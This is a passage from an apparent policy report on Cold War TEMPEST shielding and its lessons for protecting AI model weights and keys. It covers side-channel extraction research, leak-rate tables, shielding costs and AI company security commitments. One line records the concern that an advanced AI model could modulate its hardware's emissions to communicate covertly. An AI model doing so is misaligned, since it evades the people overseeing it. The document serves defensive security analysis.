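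The evidence gets weaker towards the bottom of the table, partly because some decisions are less likely to be recorded. Refusing a machine takes a meeting and a waiver takes a signature, so other people hear of both, but someone can prop a door open without writing anything down. Open doors may therefore have been far more common than the one remark suggests, or the Navy's may have been the only one.

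The claim that agencies' own staff undermined protection after it was installed thus depends mainly on the KW-26. NESTOR is a well-documented parallel, but it did not involve shielding. In both cases the purchase records would have looked excellent. NSA could have counted thousands of cipher machines with the best suppression circuit available without learning how many were using it.

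## What finally made US agencies pay for shielding, and did they overpay?

US agencies were already spending millions of dollars on TEMPEST leaks when the Defense Secretary signed a binding directive in December 1964, so no single order made them pay for shielding. The clearest success came when NSA refused to clear a new military network for all levels of secret traffic until its designers had fixed the leaks.

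The agencies later overpaid for shielding inside the United States. By the early 1990s, official reviewers thought the intelligence agencies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars guarding against a danger that was very unlikely to arise there. Shielding was probably worth the price abroad, especially in Moscow.

### Eight years of policies

In 1958 the Military Communications-Electronics Board, which worked under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, adopted the first emanations policy that all the armed services accepted. Its objective was that equipment handling secrets should not radiate beyond the area a typical installation controlled, which it set at 50 feet. Boak calls the figure somewhat arbitrary, but designers needed some number to work to. A companion document, NAG-1, specified what to measure and how sensitive the test instruments had to be. It also contained a set of curves. If a machine's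 signals rose above them, an eavesdropper could probably detect the signals from more than 50 feet away, and the machine needed more suppression.

This number was more useful than the 200 feet of the early 1950s, which set how much land a station had to guard. The new number limited a machine's emissions, so a manufacturer could design to it and a laboratory could check the result. But the policy had no budget, deadline or guidance on which machines or sites to fix first, so an agency could probably have done nothing for a year without violating it.

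Canada and Britain adopted the policy in 1959. That year, the first national plan for communications security divided the work among NSA, the three services, the CIA and the State Department. The plan stated explicitly that the problem affected any equipment that processed secrets, including computers, not only cipher machines. It called for a central body to coordinate the work, and in 1960 the US Communications Security Board created a permanent committee on compromising emanations.

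The same committee's Flexowriter rules ended in waivers at most interception sites. While still dealing with complaints about those rules, it started work on a national policy that would bind civilian agencies as well as the military. The policy would make NAG-1 the test for equipment the government bought and set a deadline for getting rid of machines that failed it.

The committee took two years to finish the policy and get agreement from some 22 agencies. In December 1964, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara signed the directive to implement it. The departments and agencies then had to write their own implementing documents, which came out slowly during 1965. Although NSA had spent years pressing everyone else to act, its own version didn't take effect until June 1966.

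The dates make the delay look worse than it was. Boak calls the last round of documents formalities and says most organisations had been following the intent of the policies for some years, as far as their technology and budgets allowed. He had an interest in saying so, because his own agency was among the latest. But he reports that the government's effort had already grown from "haphazard, halting" activities, mostly about cipher machines, into a programme worth several million dollars that covered all kinds of information-processing equipment. If that is right, the spending began before the directive, which made it harder to refuse and gave buyers a common test to write into their contracts.

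### The network that had to wait

Around 1962 NSA's staff recognised that fixing machines one at a time was not enough. A cipher machine and a printer that had each been fixed could still leak once a technician connected them, because a wire that ran too close to a line carrying secret information could pick up its signal and carry it out of the building. Poor grounding could have a similar effect. The only way to find such faults was to test the whole installation.

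One of the first systems NSA tried to evaluate this way was COMLOGNET, which Boak describes as an Army network. It was meant mainly for logistics data and connected cipher machines to switches, storage units and control consoles. NSA had the authority to approve the ciphers such a network used and the rules for using them. It told the designers that it would not authorise traffic of all classifications until the whole system was safe. The designers tested all the equipment together in a prototype at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, where they found and corrected several weaknesses. NSA then approved the system.

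The Flexowriter policy came from much the same people at about the same time, but it had far less effect. One difference is that it took away typewriters that agencies already used every day, and the head of each agency could sign a waiver to get them back. COMLOGNET's designers still needed NSA's permission. They were also working on a prototype, so they could correct a fault once in the design, while a Flexowriter site had to pay to fix or enclose each machine.

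Boak doesn't say what the prototype cost, how long it delayed the network, or whether the finished sites were as clean as the one at Fort Monmouth. The case shows that a regulator able to withhold something designers needed could get them to look for faults and fix them before launch. But it is only one case, and the account comes from an official of the agency that applied the pressure.

The power to insist on protection was not enough by itself, since even NSA's own CRITICOM network went without full low-voltage keying. NSA was also responsible for making that network run, which may have made it harder to be strict with itself than with the Army.

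For smaller systems NSA used a gentler method. Users connected the KW-7, a cipher machine, to a teleprinter of their choice, and each combination could leak in its own way. NSA authorised the three most common teleprinters for use with the KW-7 and supplied installation instructions that would prevent radiation. Users who preferred another arrangement had to test it first. NSA did the same for the KY-8, a voice unit of the NESTOR family, with a list of approved radios. The safe choice now took the least work, whereas Bell's shielded mixer in 1943 had made more work for everyone who handled it.

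NSA could not inspect everything itself. The Defense Communications System, which linked military sites around the world, had more than 50,000 circuits. The agency that managed it, under General Starbird, wrote a multivolume standard for laying out sites. Its central rule was to keep "red" circuits, which carry readable secrets, physically and electrically apart from "black" ones, which carry only enciphered or unclassified signals. Installers had to run lines through metal conduit, and at existing sites they often had to rearrange all the equipment and wiring. McNamara's directive listed the standard among the documents that applied, which made its engineering advice mandatory.

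### The bill arrives

As the programme grew, Boak says, its cost "began to look staggering", and it seemed doubtful that the government could do all the work in a reasonable time. Much of the difficulty was in retrofitting the tens of thousands of machines the government already had in use, including commercial teletypewriters that NSA had not designed.

Some of the work was also unnecessary, because the measures NSA recommended overlapped. NSA had been telling people to shield, filter, ground, separate their circuits, use conduit, lower their voltages and guard a zone, as if each were a separate duty. But if a machine radiates very little, a nearby line may pick up no stray signal and may need little filtering. A line inside metal conduit already has a kind of shield, so it may not have to run far from other lines. Boak admits that NSA took a while to realise "some fairly obvious things"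 of this sort.

Location mattered even more. Nobody could realistically pick up radio leakage from a machine in a missile silo, or in the underground centre from which the Strategic Air Command would have directed its bombers, so expensive measures to suppress the leakage there added almost no security. A ship at sea and a communications centre in Germany each needed different measures.

In 1965 NSA began to review all the published standards together. The result was Circular 90-9, which advised agencies to choose their measures based on the installation, its surroundings, the sensitivity of the traffic and the equipment in use. Boak reports that the guidelines were extremely well received, presumably because they let agencies buy less.

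NSA therefore started to loosen the requirements within about a year of McNamara's signature, before its own version of the directive had taken effect. The reasoning was sound. The 1958 policy had set a single 50-foot limit because designers needed one for machines that might end up anywhere, but using that limit to decide what a particular site should install was wasteful.

Boak's estimate of the threat supports this. He thought that a few American installations, "but very few of them", were probably under attack at the time. NSA had tried recovering intelligence from American sites under field conditions, and the results suggested that any enemy success would be fragmentary, expensive and, in most places, risky. Foreign intelligence services could more cheaply steal keys, recruit someone with access, or listen to the large volume of traffic that Americans still sent unencrypted.

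He still thought agencies had to continue. He expected opponents to turn to emanations as the United States closed off the cheaper methods, and receivers and recorders were steadily improving. He thought the threat might "change from a potential one to an actual one" unless the government cleaned up most of its equipment first. This is a reasonable argument for protecting a site before anyone attacks it, but it is hard to refute because the danger always lies a few years ahead. An agency could use it to justify almost any amount of spending.

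### Hot and cold

The requirements remained looser than those promised in the national policy. Laboratory standards issued in December 1970 explained how to test ordinary equipment but set no common limit, and each agency was responsible for deciding how much suppression it needed. In January 1971 NSA issued its first standard with both test procedures and limits for cipher machines.

In his 1981 volume, Boak writes that officials "seem to wax hot and cold" about how hard to pursue the problem. Computer screens had recently revived their interest. Screens radiated strongly, so testers no longer had to persuade a sceptical administrator with charts of squiggles. They could hand him a fully legible photocopy of what was on his own screen and show that they could recover it instantly from hundreds of yards away. Boak says that this got people's attention, but that the effect of such demonstrations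 was often short-lived and officials soon had to be taught again.

Meanwhile new kinds of computer were spreading faster than NSA could track them. Trained technicians were becoming scarcer, and some test schedules had slipped by as much as two years. Boak had earlier judged that the problem was reasonably well in hand outside unusually difficult places. He now suspected that this judgement "may have been too sanguine".

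The government wrote another national policy in 1981. According to *Background on TEMPEST*, a Congressional Research Service memorandum (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), the policy made the head of each federal agency responsible for managing the risk and ensuring that contractors complied. NSA was to supply guidance and technical analysis.

Five years later Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) reviewed the Defense Department's TEMPEST practices in *DOD TEMPEST Protection* (1986). Representative Glenn English, who chaired a House subcommittee on government information, had requested the review in September 1984. Nobody knew what the department spent on TEMPEST in total, but estimates ran to hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

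The auditors found that the services sometimes bought protection without determining whether they needed it. They also found that the services and their contractors sometimes processed classified information without any TEMPEST evaluation. According to GAO, the department had issued conflicting memoranda, so each service interpreted the policy in its own way. The Defense Investigative Service, which carried out many of the evaluations, thought its staff were not adequately trained to do them.

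So the large budget is poor evidence that the right places had protection. One contractor could have a shielded room it didn't need while another kept secrets on a machine nobody had checked. GAO recommended that the department require an evaluation before anyone installed countermeasures, both to save money and to make sure classified information was properly protected. The department put such a rule, with a dollar threshold, into a new Directive 5200.19, but only in February 1990, 25 years after McNamara signed an earlier directive with the same number.

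### The retreat at home

In 1991 the CIA's inspector general called for a review of TEMPEST requirements inside the United States, and this time officials had to assess the threat first. The review suggested that hundreds of millions of dollars had been spent protecting against a weakness with "a very low probability of exploitation". The intelligence agencies then began to cut their domestic requirements.

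The Joint Security Commission (1994), a panel that reported to the Defense Secretary and the Director of Central Intelligence, examined the issue two years later. Its chapter *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security* calls strict TEMPEST protection within the United States "a prime example of a security excess". Computers built to the standard usually cost twice as much as ordinary ones. Some sites had two or three overlapping kinds of protection, and nobody had considered either the cost or the threat. One aerospace company was renovating a building for two secret American programmes, which required completely separate areas and TEMPEST protection. Preventing each programme from picking up the other's emanations raised the cost of the renovation from $1.5 million to $3 million.

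The commission recommended that agencies use TEMPEST countermeasures inside the United States only in response to specific evidence of a threat, and only with the approval of the head of the department or agency. In the 1960s, an agency had needed a waiver from its head to go without protection. By the time of the commission's recommendation, many agencies were already waiving the requirements.

The commission had been asked for a cheaper and simpler system, and it concentrated on domestic sites because it saw the greatest savings there. It also wrote just after the Cold War, when money was short and the main opponent had disappeared. A lack of known attacks is weaker evidence of safety here than it is for burglary, because someone who records radio signals from a nearby building leaves no damage and nothing missing. Some agencies kept their protection, arguing that it discouraged attempts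 and that better technology would make this kind of eavesdropping a more serious threat later.

The case for cutting back rested on the difficulty of eavesdropping as well as the lack of known attacks. An eavesdropper needs expertise and a good deal of time close to the target, and a foreign service would need both in a country where the FBI was looking for it. Anderson's *Side Channels* reports that, according to the documents Edward Snowden leaked, the main American target for such techniques was the foreign missions to the United Nations in New York. Even there, it reports, American spies used them only against the handful of countries whose computers they could not break into with malware. The Americans had the advantage of listening on their own territory, as the Soviets did in Moscow.

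The distinction between home and abroad was imperfect. Boak mentions a Soviet intelligence trawler that had loitered for many months off Guam, an American island where B-52 bombers operated, and nobody knew whether it was collecting only ordinary radio traffic or emanations as well. But the distinction was a much better guide to spending than a uniform rule, and the commission continued to support an active programme overseas.

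The government moved towards judging each site separately. A new national instruction, NSTISS's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (1993), appeared in November, three months before the commission reported. The new national policy relied on certified TEMPEST technical authorities, specialists who had to record the measures agencies applied. The commission liked the looser rules but worried that the policy set no standard for measuring a facility, so different authorities might demand different things. Today's SCIFs, the secure rooms for the most sensitive intelligence, also get radio shielding case by case.

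### Too much on one leak, too little on others

Anderson extends his criticism to NATO governments in general, which he says spent billions of dollars a year on shielding from the 1960s onwards. After the Cold War, he writes, people began to realise that usually nobody had been listening. Governments then switched to ordinary commercial equipment for almost everything and used the zone ratings to cut costs.

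Anderson's figure is hard to compare with GAO's hundreds of millions because it covers several countries and he gives no year or source. Inflation may explain part of the difference, since a dollar in 1986 bought about as much as $2.40 did when his book appeared. By both estimates the expense was large and lasting, even though the Signal Corps had earlier turned down Bell's mixer.

The "usually" in Anderson's judgement is important because some shielding was a response to a real attack. In 1960 British scientists noticed a faint copy of the plain text in the French embassy's enciphered traffic from London, and they built equipment to read it. The Soviets became very good at exploiting such signals and used them against America's European allies. When the Americans and British found out, they went back to enciphering their more sensitive messages by hand as a stopgap, then started putting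 cipher equipment in shielded rooms at vulnerable embassies. Shielding ordinary offices in friendly territory still looks like waste.

Anderson also thinks defenders neglected other side channels. In the late 1990s researchers showed how to extract the secret key from a smartcard by measuring the power it drew, and every card then on sale was vulnerable. Banks and others had to delay their smartcards by two or three years. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks in which one program on a computer chip infers the secrets of another from small differences in timing. Academics had been publishing related attacks for more than a decade, and Anderson says the chip makers should have given them more attention. The software fixes could slow some work by 15 percent.

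A metal room would not have stopped either attack. The Cold War programme was designed to stop a listener outside the building, but a smartcard thief can hold the card, and a Spectre attacker is already running software on the machine. The agencies had reason to worry about outside listeners because they had done such listening themselves. Once they had a budget, a standard and specialists for that one kind of leak, continuing to improve the defence against it was probably easier than asking which leak an attacker would use next.

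The latest official account, a memorandum by Jaikaran and Benson, leaves open whether the government now spends too little. Senator Ron Wyden published it in 2026 and asked GAO for a new investigation. Jaikaran and Benson found no uniform federal policy on TEMPEST and no GAO review since 1986, and they note that the 1986 audit does not appear to have tested whether the countermeasures worked. The 2001 federal standard for cipher modules mentioned TEMPEST, but the 2019 version dropped it. Jaikaran and Benson used only public documents, however, and much of the subject is still classified, so there may be rules they could not see.

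The memorandum also gives reasons why the danger may have fallen. Ordinary hacking now works so well that an attacker rarely needs to collect emanations. A large data centre runs many computers at once, which masks the signals of each, and it usually stands at some distance from its neighbours. Data centres have both features for reasons unrelated to TEMPEST, so nobody had to be persuaded to pay for them. But the memorandum adds that a foreign intelligence service may still prefer to collect emanations in some situations, because it can listen without planting anything the victim might find.

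### When is it skipping?

An unshielded machine is not by itself evidence of negligence. Boak told his students in 1966 that the aim was to make recovering intelligence take an opponent more resources than the intelligence was worth, not to make every message absolutely secure. The Army, for example, reasonably gave very low priority to securing its teletypewriter link to Arlington Cemetery, which was used for arranging funerals.

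Some invented odds show how much the value of shielding can vary by site. Suppose that shielding a site costs $1.5 million, about what the aerospace company's renovation added. If the chance that the shield will ever prevent a successful interception is one in ten, as it might be at an exposed embassy in Moscow, it is worth buying if a leak would do more than $15 million of damage. If the chance is one in a thousand, as it might be at a site in Ohio, the damage would have to exceed $1.5 billion.

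We can therefore say that an organisation skips a control when it goes without one that would have been worth the price at that site, or when it never finds out whether one would have been. By this standard, no control was skipped at the missile silo, because someone had worked out why an eavesdropper could not get near it. The contractors who processed secrets without an evaluation did skip one, even if their buildings later proved to be safe. The interception sites that kept their Flexowriters are in between, because they called it a calculated risk but no calculation survives in the public record.

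Simply counting refusals and waivers would equate the Signal Corps' reasoned refusal in 1943 with the neglect after the war, and make the American record look worse than it was. Judging the 1980s by spending alone would overstate how well agencies did.

An organisation that merely disliked the expense would also say "it isn't worth it here". Boak concedes in 1981 that the value of communications security can rarely be put into numbers, because it is seldom the only reason an operation succeeds or fails. He adds that builders or budget officials had called the security of almost every machine NSA made excessive. Some of them were surely right. To tell which, someone has to examine the particular site and who might attack it, preferably someone who neither pays for the shielding nor sells it.

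## Would shielding protect an AI model, and what would it cost?

Shielding would help an AI company protect small secrets, especially its encryption keys. It matters less for model weights, which are usually too large to leak quickly by radio. The metal and filters look cheap, at 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the hardware they would enclose, according to one estimate from May 2026. Delays and idle machines would probably cost more than these parts.

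### What researchers have recovered from AI chips

Researchers have recovered the structure of AI models from several metres away. They have recovered weights only from small models or one weight at a time, and mostly with a probe right next to the chip.

In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues tested a system for working out a neural network's structure, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. They tested it on five high-end consumer graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most AI models. The system worked from up to six metres away and through walls. It identified where one layer ended and the next began with 97.6 percent accuracy, and estimated the layers' settings with 94.0 percent accuracy. A thief who learned this much would have the model's design but would still have to train the model.

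Weights are harder to recover. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an experiment called BarraCUDA, in which researchers extracted weights from a network running on an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small board for devices such as robots. They needed physical access to the board, knowledge of the model's structure, and about 15 million recordings, which took ten days to collect.

Some of the same researchers later extracted weights from the Tensor Cores of a newer Jetson board (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026, *Kraken*). Tensor Cores are specialised circuits that do most of the computation in large language models, and earlier experiments had attacked only a GPU's general-purpose circuits. The researchers then ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on an RTX 4090 gaming card. From a metre away, through a sheet of glass, they could still detect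 a signal that depended on the weights.

To see whether an eavesdropper could use that signal, Horvath and colleagues tried to identify one weight from 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked near the top of their list, but they assumed that the eavesdropper already knew the seven neighbouring weights. They call the distant attack "not yet practical" and say that metal shielding would stop it. Shielding would do less against a probe beside the chip, because someone who can place one is already inside the shield.

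As recently as October 2026, *Guess My Weight* was about recovering a single 32-bit weight from measurements of power use. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, reviewed the field for the blog Computer Architecture Today and concluded that side channels have revealed the structure of models, but that none can reliably recover weights at the scale of a large language model. He thinks attackers would do better to collect rough information, such as how many weights are zero, and use it to train an imitation.

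These experiments could overstate or understate the risk. None of them used a data centre accelerator, and a hall with thousands of chips running at once is a much noisier target than one gaming card on a bench. But the SL5 attacker is assumed to be years ahead of published research. None of the experiments extracted an encryption key from an AI chip. IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, still lists keys among the secrets at risk, and researchers have extracted them from many other kinds of chip by the same general means.

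### How long a leak would take

These researchers all listened to signals that a chip gave off by accident. A machine can leak much faster if someone has planted software or hardware in it that transmits on purpose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, collects measured rates for such transmissions in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). In one experiment, software sent 100,000 bits per second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall using only an ordinary computer's standard parts.

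MIRI also proposes a set of defences that would tolerate a remaining leak of a few thousand bits per second. Its example, 5,000 bits per second, is a limit the defences are supposed to enforce, not a measured leak. A model with 70 billion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 560 billion bits and would take about three and a half years to leak at that rate. A 256-bit encryption key would take about a twentieth of a second.

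Slowly changing magnetic fields pass through metal enclosures that stop radio waves, and in another experiment that MIRI cites, software sent 40 bits per second out of a closed metal cage to a receiver 1.5 metres away. Bell's engineers had similar trouble with magnetic fields in 1943. Distance is still a good remedy because the fields fade quickly.

The table shows how long five secrets would take to leak at each of these rates. The sizes of the research note and the set of adjusted weights are only illustrative.

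| Secret | 40 bits/s (magnetic, through metal) | 5,000 bits/s (MIRI's tolerated leak) | 100,000 bits/s (radio, through concrete) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 6 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.003 seconds |
| Research note of 50 kilobytes | 3 hours | 80 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 10 million adjusted weights, two bytes each | 46 days | 9 hours | 27 minutes |
| 70 billion weights, one byte each | 440 years | 3.5 years | 65 days |
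| 1 trillion weights, one byte each | 6,300 years | 51 years | 2.5 years |

The table includes the adjusted weights because developers often adapt a public model by changing only a small part of it. Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief can download the public model and then needs to recover only the changes.

Shielding has some value against the theft of a full set of weights. At 100,000 bits per second, an unshielded machine could transmit the 70-billion-parameter model in about two months, and ten machines transmitting different parts without interfering with one another could do it in a week. But the attacker would first have to plant something inside, then keep a receiver within a few metres the whole time. Reducing the leak to 5,000 bits per second makes this plan hopeless for the largest models.

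Shielding does almost nothing to protect a key. The times in the table are a best case for the thief, because they assume that the planted software can read the key. A thief who can only listen has to work out the key from many faint measurements. Thiergart and colleagues propose that each accelerator keep its keys in a store that the surrounding computer cannot read, which would make the keys harder for planted software to get too.

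A stolen key is also useless without a copy of the encrypted weights. If the limit on outgoing data works, a thief cannot get that copy over the network. But under the SL5 draft, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, and someone could steal a drive on the way. The encryption would then be the only protection, so keeping the key inside the building would matter a great deal.

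### Cheaper ways to steal a model

Boak thought in 1966 that foreign intelligence services had cheaper options than collecting emanations, such as recruiting someone with access. The same is true today for attackers targeting AI companies.

Shielding does not stop an insider from carrying secrets out of a room. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A separate RAND report on protecting research insights identifies 44 ways to attack them, and shielding can block only a few of these.

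Attackers could also steal weights by breaking into the network. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report which found that neither AI companies nor their data centres could keep a capable state from stealing weights. A former OpenAI researcher consulted for the report described two weaknesses that would allow such a theft. Someone had reported one of them on the company's internal chat, but nobody had dealt with it. Shielding a data centre also does not protect copies kept elsewhere. Thiergart said in a talk, *Security*, that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

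A rival may not need a model's weights, because it can train its own model on the stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. In September 2026 three US agencies (NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory, the agencies said that the six had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) since at least late 2024, and that this significantly shortened development and made it cheaper. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, reports that one company, MiniMax, accounted for more than 13 million exchanges.

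Shielding has no effect on distillation, which requires no spy, antenna or stolen key. The outputs leave the data centre through the connection that the company built for its customers. However, distillation produces an imitation, and the White House official Michael Kratsios has argued that the abilities of such models may not last, Axios reports.

If these were the only considerations, a company would do best to spend its money on vetting staff and securing its networks rather than on shielding. The argument is weaker for a model the company does not release. Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft mainly for a developer whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Such a developer might earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it. Outsiders could not distil a model they cannot query, so they would have more reason to steal the weights.

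If the developer had also isolated its network and vetted its staff, collecting emanations could become one of an attacker's easier remaining options. Boak made a similar prediction in the 1960s, and reviewers in the 1990s found little sign that it had come true inside the United States. A company could reasonably fix its networks first and put off shielding, but shielding takes years to plan.

### What the SL5 draft asks a company to build

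Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but do not ask them to operate at it now. They argue that secure buildings and new chip features take longer than six months to add, so a company that waits until it is sure it needs them will not have them in time.

The buildings would follow the US government's rules for SCIFs, the rooms that hold its most closely guarded intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound, and openings for air, power or pipes must not weaken it. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the staff store secret material. Cables that carry traffic from the most protected computers to other buildings run through hardened conduit with alarms. The government requires this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft also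 requires it for encrypted traffic.

The company's own security chief or a site manager would certify that the building complies. Which of the government's rules apply would depend on whether the company is guarding only against theft of weights and keys, or also against sabotage and theft of research.

The shielded racks inside the building would have to weaken signals by 100 decibels, letting out only one ten-billionth of a signal's power. Thiergart and colleagues describe them as a second layer of defence, or a way to separate one group of machines from another. They also mention the possibility that an advanced AI model could vary its computer's emissions to communicate secretly, which nobody had to consider in the Cold War.

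Shielding both the room and the racks closely resembles the overlapping protection that the Joint Security Commission criticised in 1994. The case for it is stronger here because the draft assumes a much stronger attacker than most American sites faced. But Thiergart and colleagues still list as open questions whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, which TEMPEST zone the rooms belong in, and whether a company should isolate its weights by rack, by room or by building. They have also not decided how far separate secure areas may share power and cooling. Until they answer these questions, nobody can calculate the cost of a compliant building with much confidence.

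### What the parts would cost

MIRI estimates that sheet-metal enclosures, power filters, radio jammers, sensors and other parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for a group of eight racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The racks are worth about $4 million each, or $32 million together, so the parts would cost roughly 0.1 to 0.5 percent of their price. A data centre with 1,000 racks has 125 such groups, so its parts would cost $4.4 million to $18.8 million, compared with $4 billion for the racks.

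The metal is the cheapest item. MIRI puts the raw steel for one enclosure at a few hundred dollars, though cutting and assembling it would cost more. The filters are probably the largest expense and the main reason the estimate is so wide, since manufacturers make most of them to order by hand. For the lower figure, MIRI added up the prices of a filter's main components and doubled the total to cover assembly and testing.

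The largest US technology companies could easily afford such sums. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that these companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. Applying MIRI's percentages to all of it gives roughly $0.7 billion to $3 billion, but the true figure would be lower because racks are only part of that spending.

But MIRI's estimate is for verifying an international agreement on AI, where inspectors would check that a data centre's owner was not secretly sending data past their monitors. The owner loses if it is caught cheating even once, so the defences can rely partly on deterrence. An AI company cannot rely on deterrence against spies, because a spy may steal a key in less than a second and never come back.

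The tolerated leak is the more serious problem. Several thousand bits per second is harmless when the aim is to prevent secret training runs, but it could leak an encryption key almost instantly. Shielding at MIRI's low price would therefore give decent protection to weights but very little to keys, which are the main reason to shield an AI data centre against spies.

Meeting the SL5 draft's specification would cost more. MIRI notes that some existing enclosures achieve about 100 decibels of shielding at radio frequencies. But a group of AI racks needs large openings for air, power cables and optical fibre, and each opening requires complicated work to keep signals in. MIRI avoids this work by using cheaper enclosures and masking the remaining signals with noise from the jammers.

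The estimate is also a work in progress from a three-week research project. The prices assume that factories are making the parts for data centres worldwide. They leave out guards, downtime and inspections, some of which would cost more than the parts. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices could ruin tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware each time. A company that owns its racks would not have to destroy them, but the SL5 draft requires it to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays.

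None of these figures is a construction price for a shielded building, and a retrofit would probably cost more than shielding included in the original design. The aerospace company's secure renovation doubled in price in the early 1990s, which is a reason for caution, though the company was not renovating a computer hall.

Computers built to the TEMPEST standard cost about twice as much as ordinary ones at the time, but that ratio almost certainly doesn't apply to shielded racks. Under the SL5 draft, a $4 million machine would go inside a metal cabinet, and Nvidia wouldn't have to redesign it to radiate less. Doubling the price of 1,000 racks would add $4 billion. The full specification would add less than 5 percent to the price of the racks, even if it cost ten times MIRI's upper figure.

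### Heat, repairs and lost time

The Signal Corps turned down Bell's shielded mixer in 1943 because it overheated, was hard to repair and had to go back to a workshop for rebuilding. AI companies would face the same overheating and repair problems on a much larger scale.

According to ASHRAE's *Integrated Design Principles*, guidance from an international society of heating and cooling engineers, the power draw of AI racks has risen from about 120 kilowatts to several hundred, and megawatt racks are coming. Even a 120-kilowatt rack gives off as much heat as 60 two-kilowatt electric heaters. Bell's engineers had little choice but to trap the heat of the mixer's relays inside its casing, but a modern rack can send much of its heat out through water pipes, which need smaller openings than air ducts. The pipes and the water in them can carry signals, however, so MIRI suggests letting the water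 fall through open air inside a tank, which breaks the path. It recommends metal honeycomb vents and ducts with sharp bends for the remaining airflow. Designers can therefore deal with the heat if they know about the shielding when they plan the cooling.

Repairs would be slower. A technician would have to open a shielded enclosure to reach a faulty part. Under the SL5 draft, at least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present whenever anyone is in the secure area, and they must escort anyone without that clearance, including the vendor's engineers. Staff in a busy hall would also be tempted to leave the enclosure open between jobs to save time.

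The objection about rebuilding is weaker today. MIRI's enclosures and filters go around existing racks, much like the filters AFSA fitted to the 131-B2 in the early 1950s. But installers would still need to cut into power and cooling lines, and the racks would presumably be idle during the work.

Idle time could cost a company more than the shielding parts. If the company replaces its $4 billion worth of racks after five years, each day of use costs about $2.2 million in hardware, so the parts in MIRI's estimate cost as much as two to nine idle days. If shielding delayed the data centre's opening by a month, the company would lose about $67 million, more than three times the upper estimate for the parts. If slower repairs reduced the racks' useful work by 1 percent, it would lose $8 million a year. These figures exclude the damage from falling behind a competitor, which a company may fear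 most.

So delay is probably a bigger drawback of shielding than its price, unless the company plans for it early enough to avoid any delay. If the shield is built with the rest of the building, the only drawbacks might be its price and some slower repairs. This is the best argument for starting years ahead, and it holds even for a company that doubts it will ever need SL5.

Network isolation would slow researchers down more than shielding would. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive programming on the machines that hold the weights, so researchers could no longer try out a change there and immediately see the result. They would have to test and sign all code before running it there. Much experimental work could continue on other computers inside the secure network, but training across several sites might depend on couriers carrying drives once a day. An emergency would add pressure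 to relax the rules. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) notes that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain and recover from a security breach.

RAND's design for a data centre that only runs finished models avoids much of this conflict by giving up flexibility from the start. The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and includes only the features needed for that purpose. Engineers would then check the most important components using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design behaves as intended. This is practical only if the components are simple and rarely change.

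In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Comer, who works at RAND, and Young make similar choices for protecting an AI data centre from a hostile state. They treat the data centre as a kind of factory, with fixed software, no networking, few people on site and strict limits on what may enter. Users would have to accept delays and intermittent service. Comer and Young think adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

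RAND recommends designing its facility in detail and building prototypes next. An emergency service that needs a trustworthy model could probably tolerate the restrictions, but a company could not train its next model there because its researchers change their code constantly.

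## Which costly security measures have AI companies bought, promised or put off?

AI companies have accepted some expensive security measures, but mostly in software and working procedures. Anthropic reports that it limits the data leaving its systems, requires two people to authorise certain actions, and has built a prototype of an isolated working environment. It left the physical controls out of the prototype and does not mention radio shielding in its public account of these measures.

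Most of the detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, because it publishes dated security goals, archives the old ones and explains each change. Outsiders can therefore see when it postponed or weakened a promise. A company that publishes less can do the same without outsiders noticing, so Anthropic's known delays do not show that it is less careful than its rivals.

### The controls in place

Anthropic's main public commitment is its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023. In the early versions, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and it sorted these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes ASL-2 security as enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 protects model weights against thieves who do not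 work for a state, and ASL-4 would protect them against state-level theft.

In October 2024 Anthropic listed the security controls it planned for ASL-3 (Anthropic, 2026). Access to model weights would be temporary, and an employee would need a hardware key, a stated reason and authorisation from several people. Decoy files that look like model weights would help to catch intruders. Anthropic called the list non-binding, but said that many of the measures were already in place.

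Anthropic also planned physical measures, including mock break-ins and regular sweeps of its premises for hidden surveillance devices and intruders. The sweeps resemble the Cold War searches of embassies more than the shielded rooms. A sweep can find a planted microphone, but it doesn't block the signals that ordinary equipment gives off. Sweeps are also easy to start or stop because they don't require altering a building.

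In its May 2025 ASL-3 report, Anthropic said it had already introduced limits on outgoing bandwidth, rules for changing its systems, control over the software on employees' computers, and two-party authorisation.

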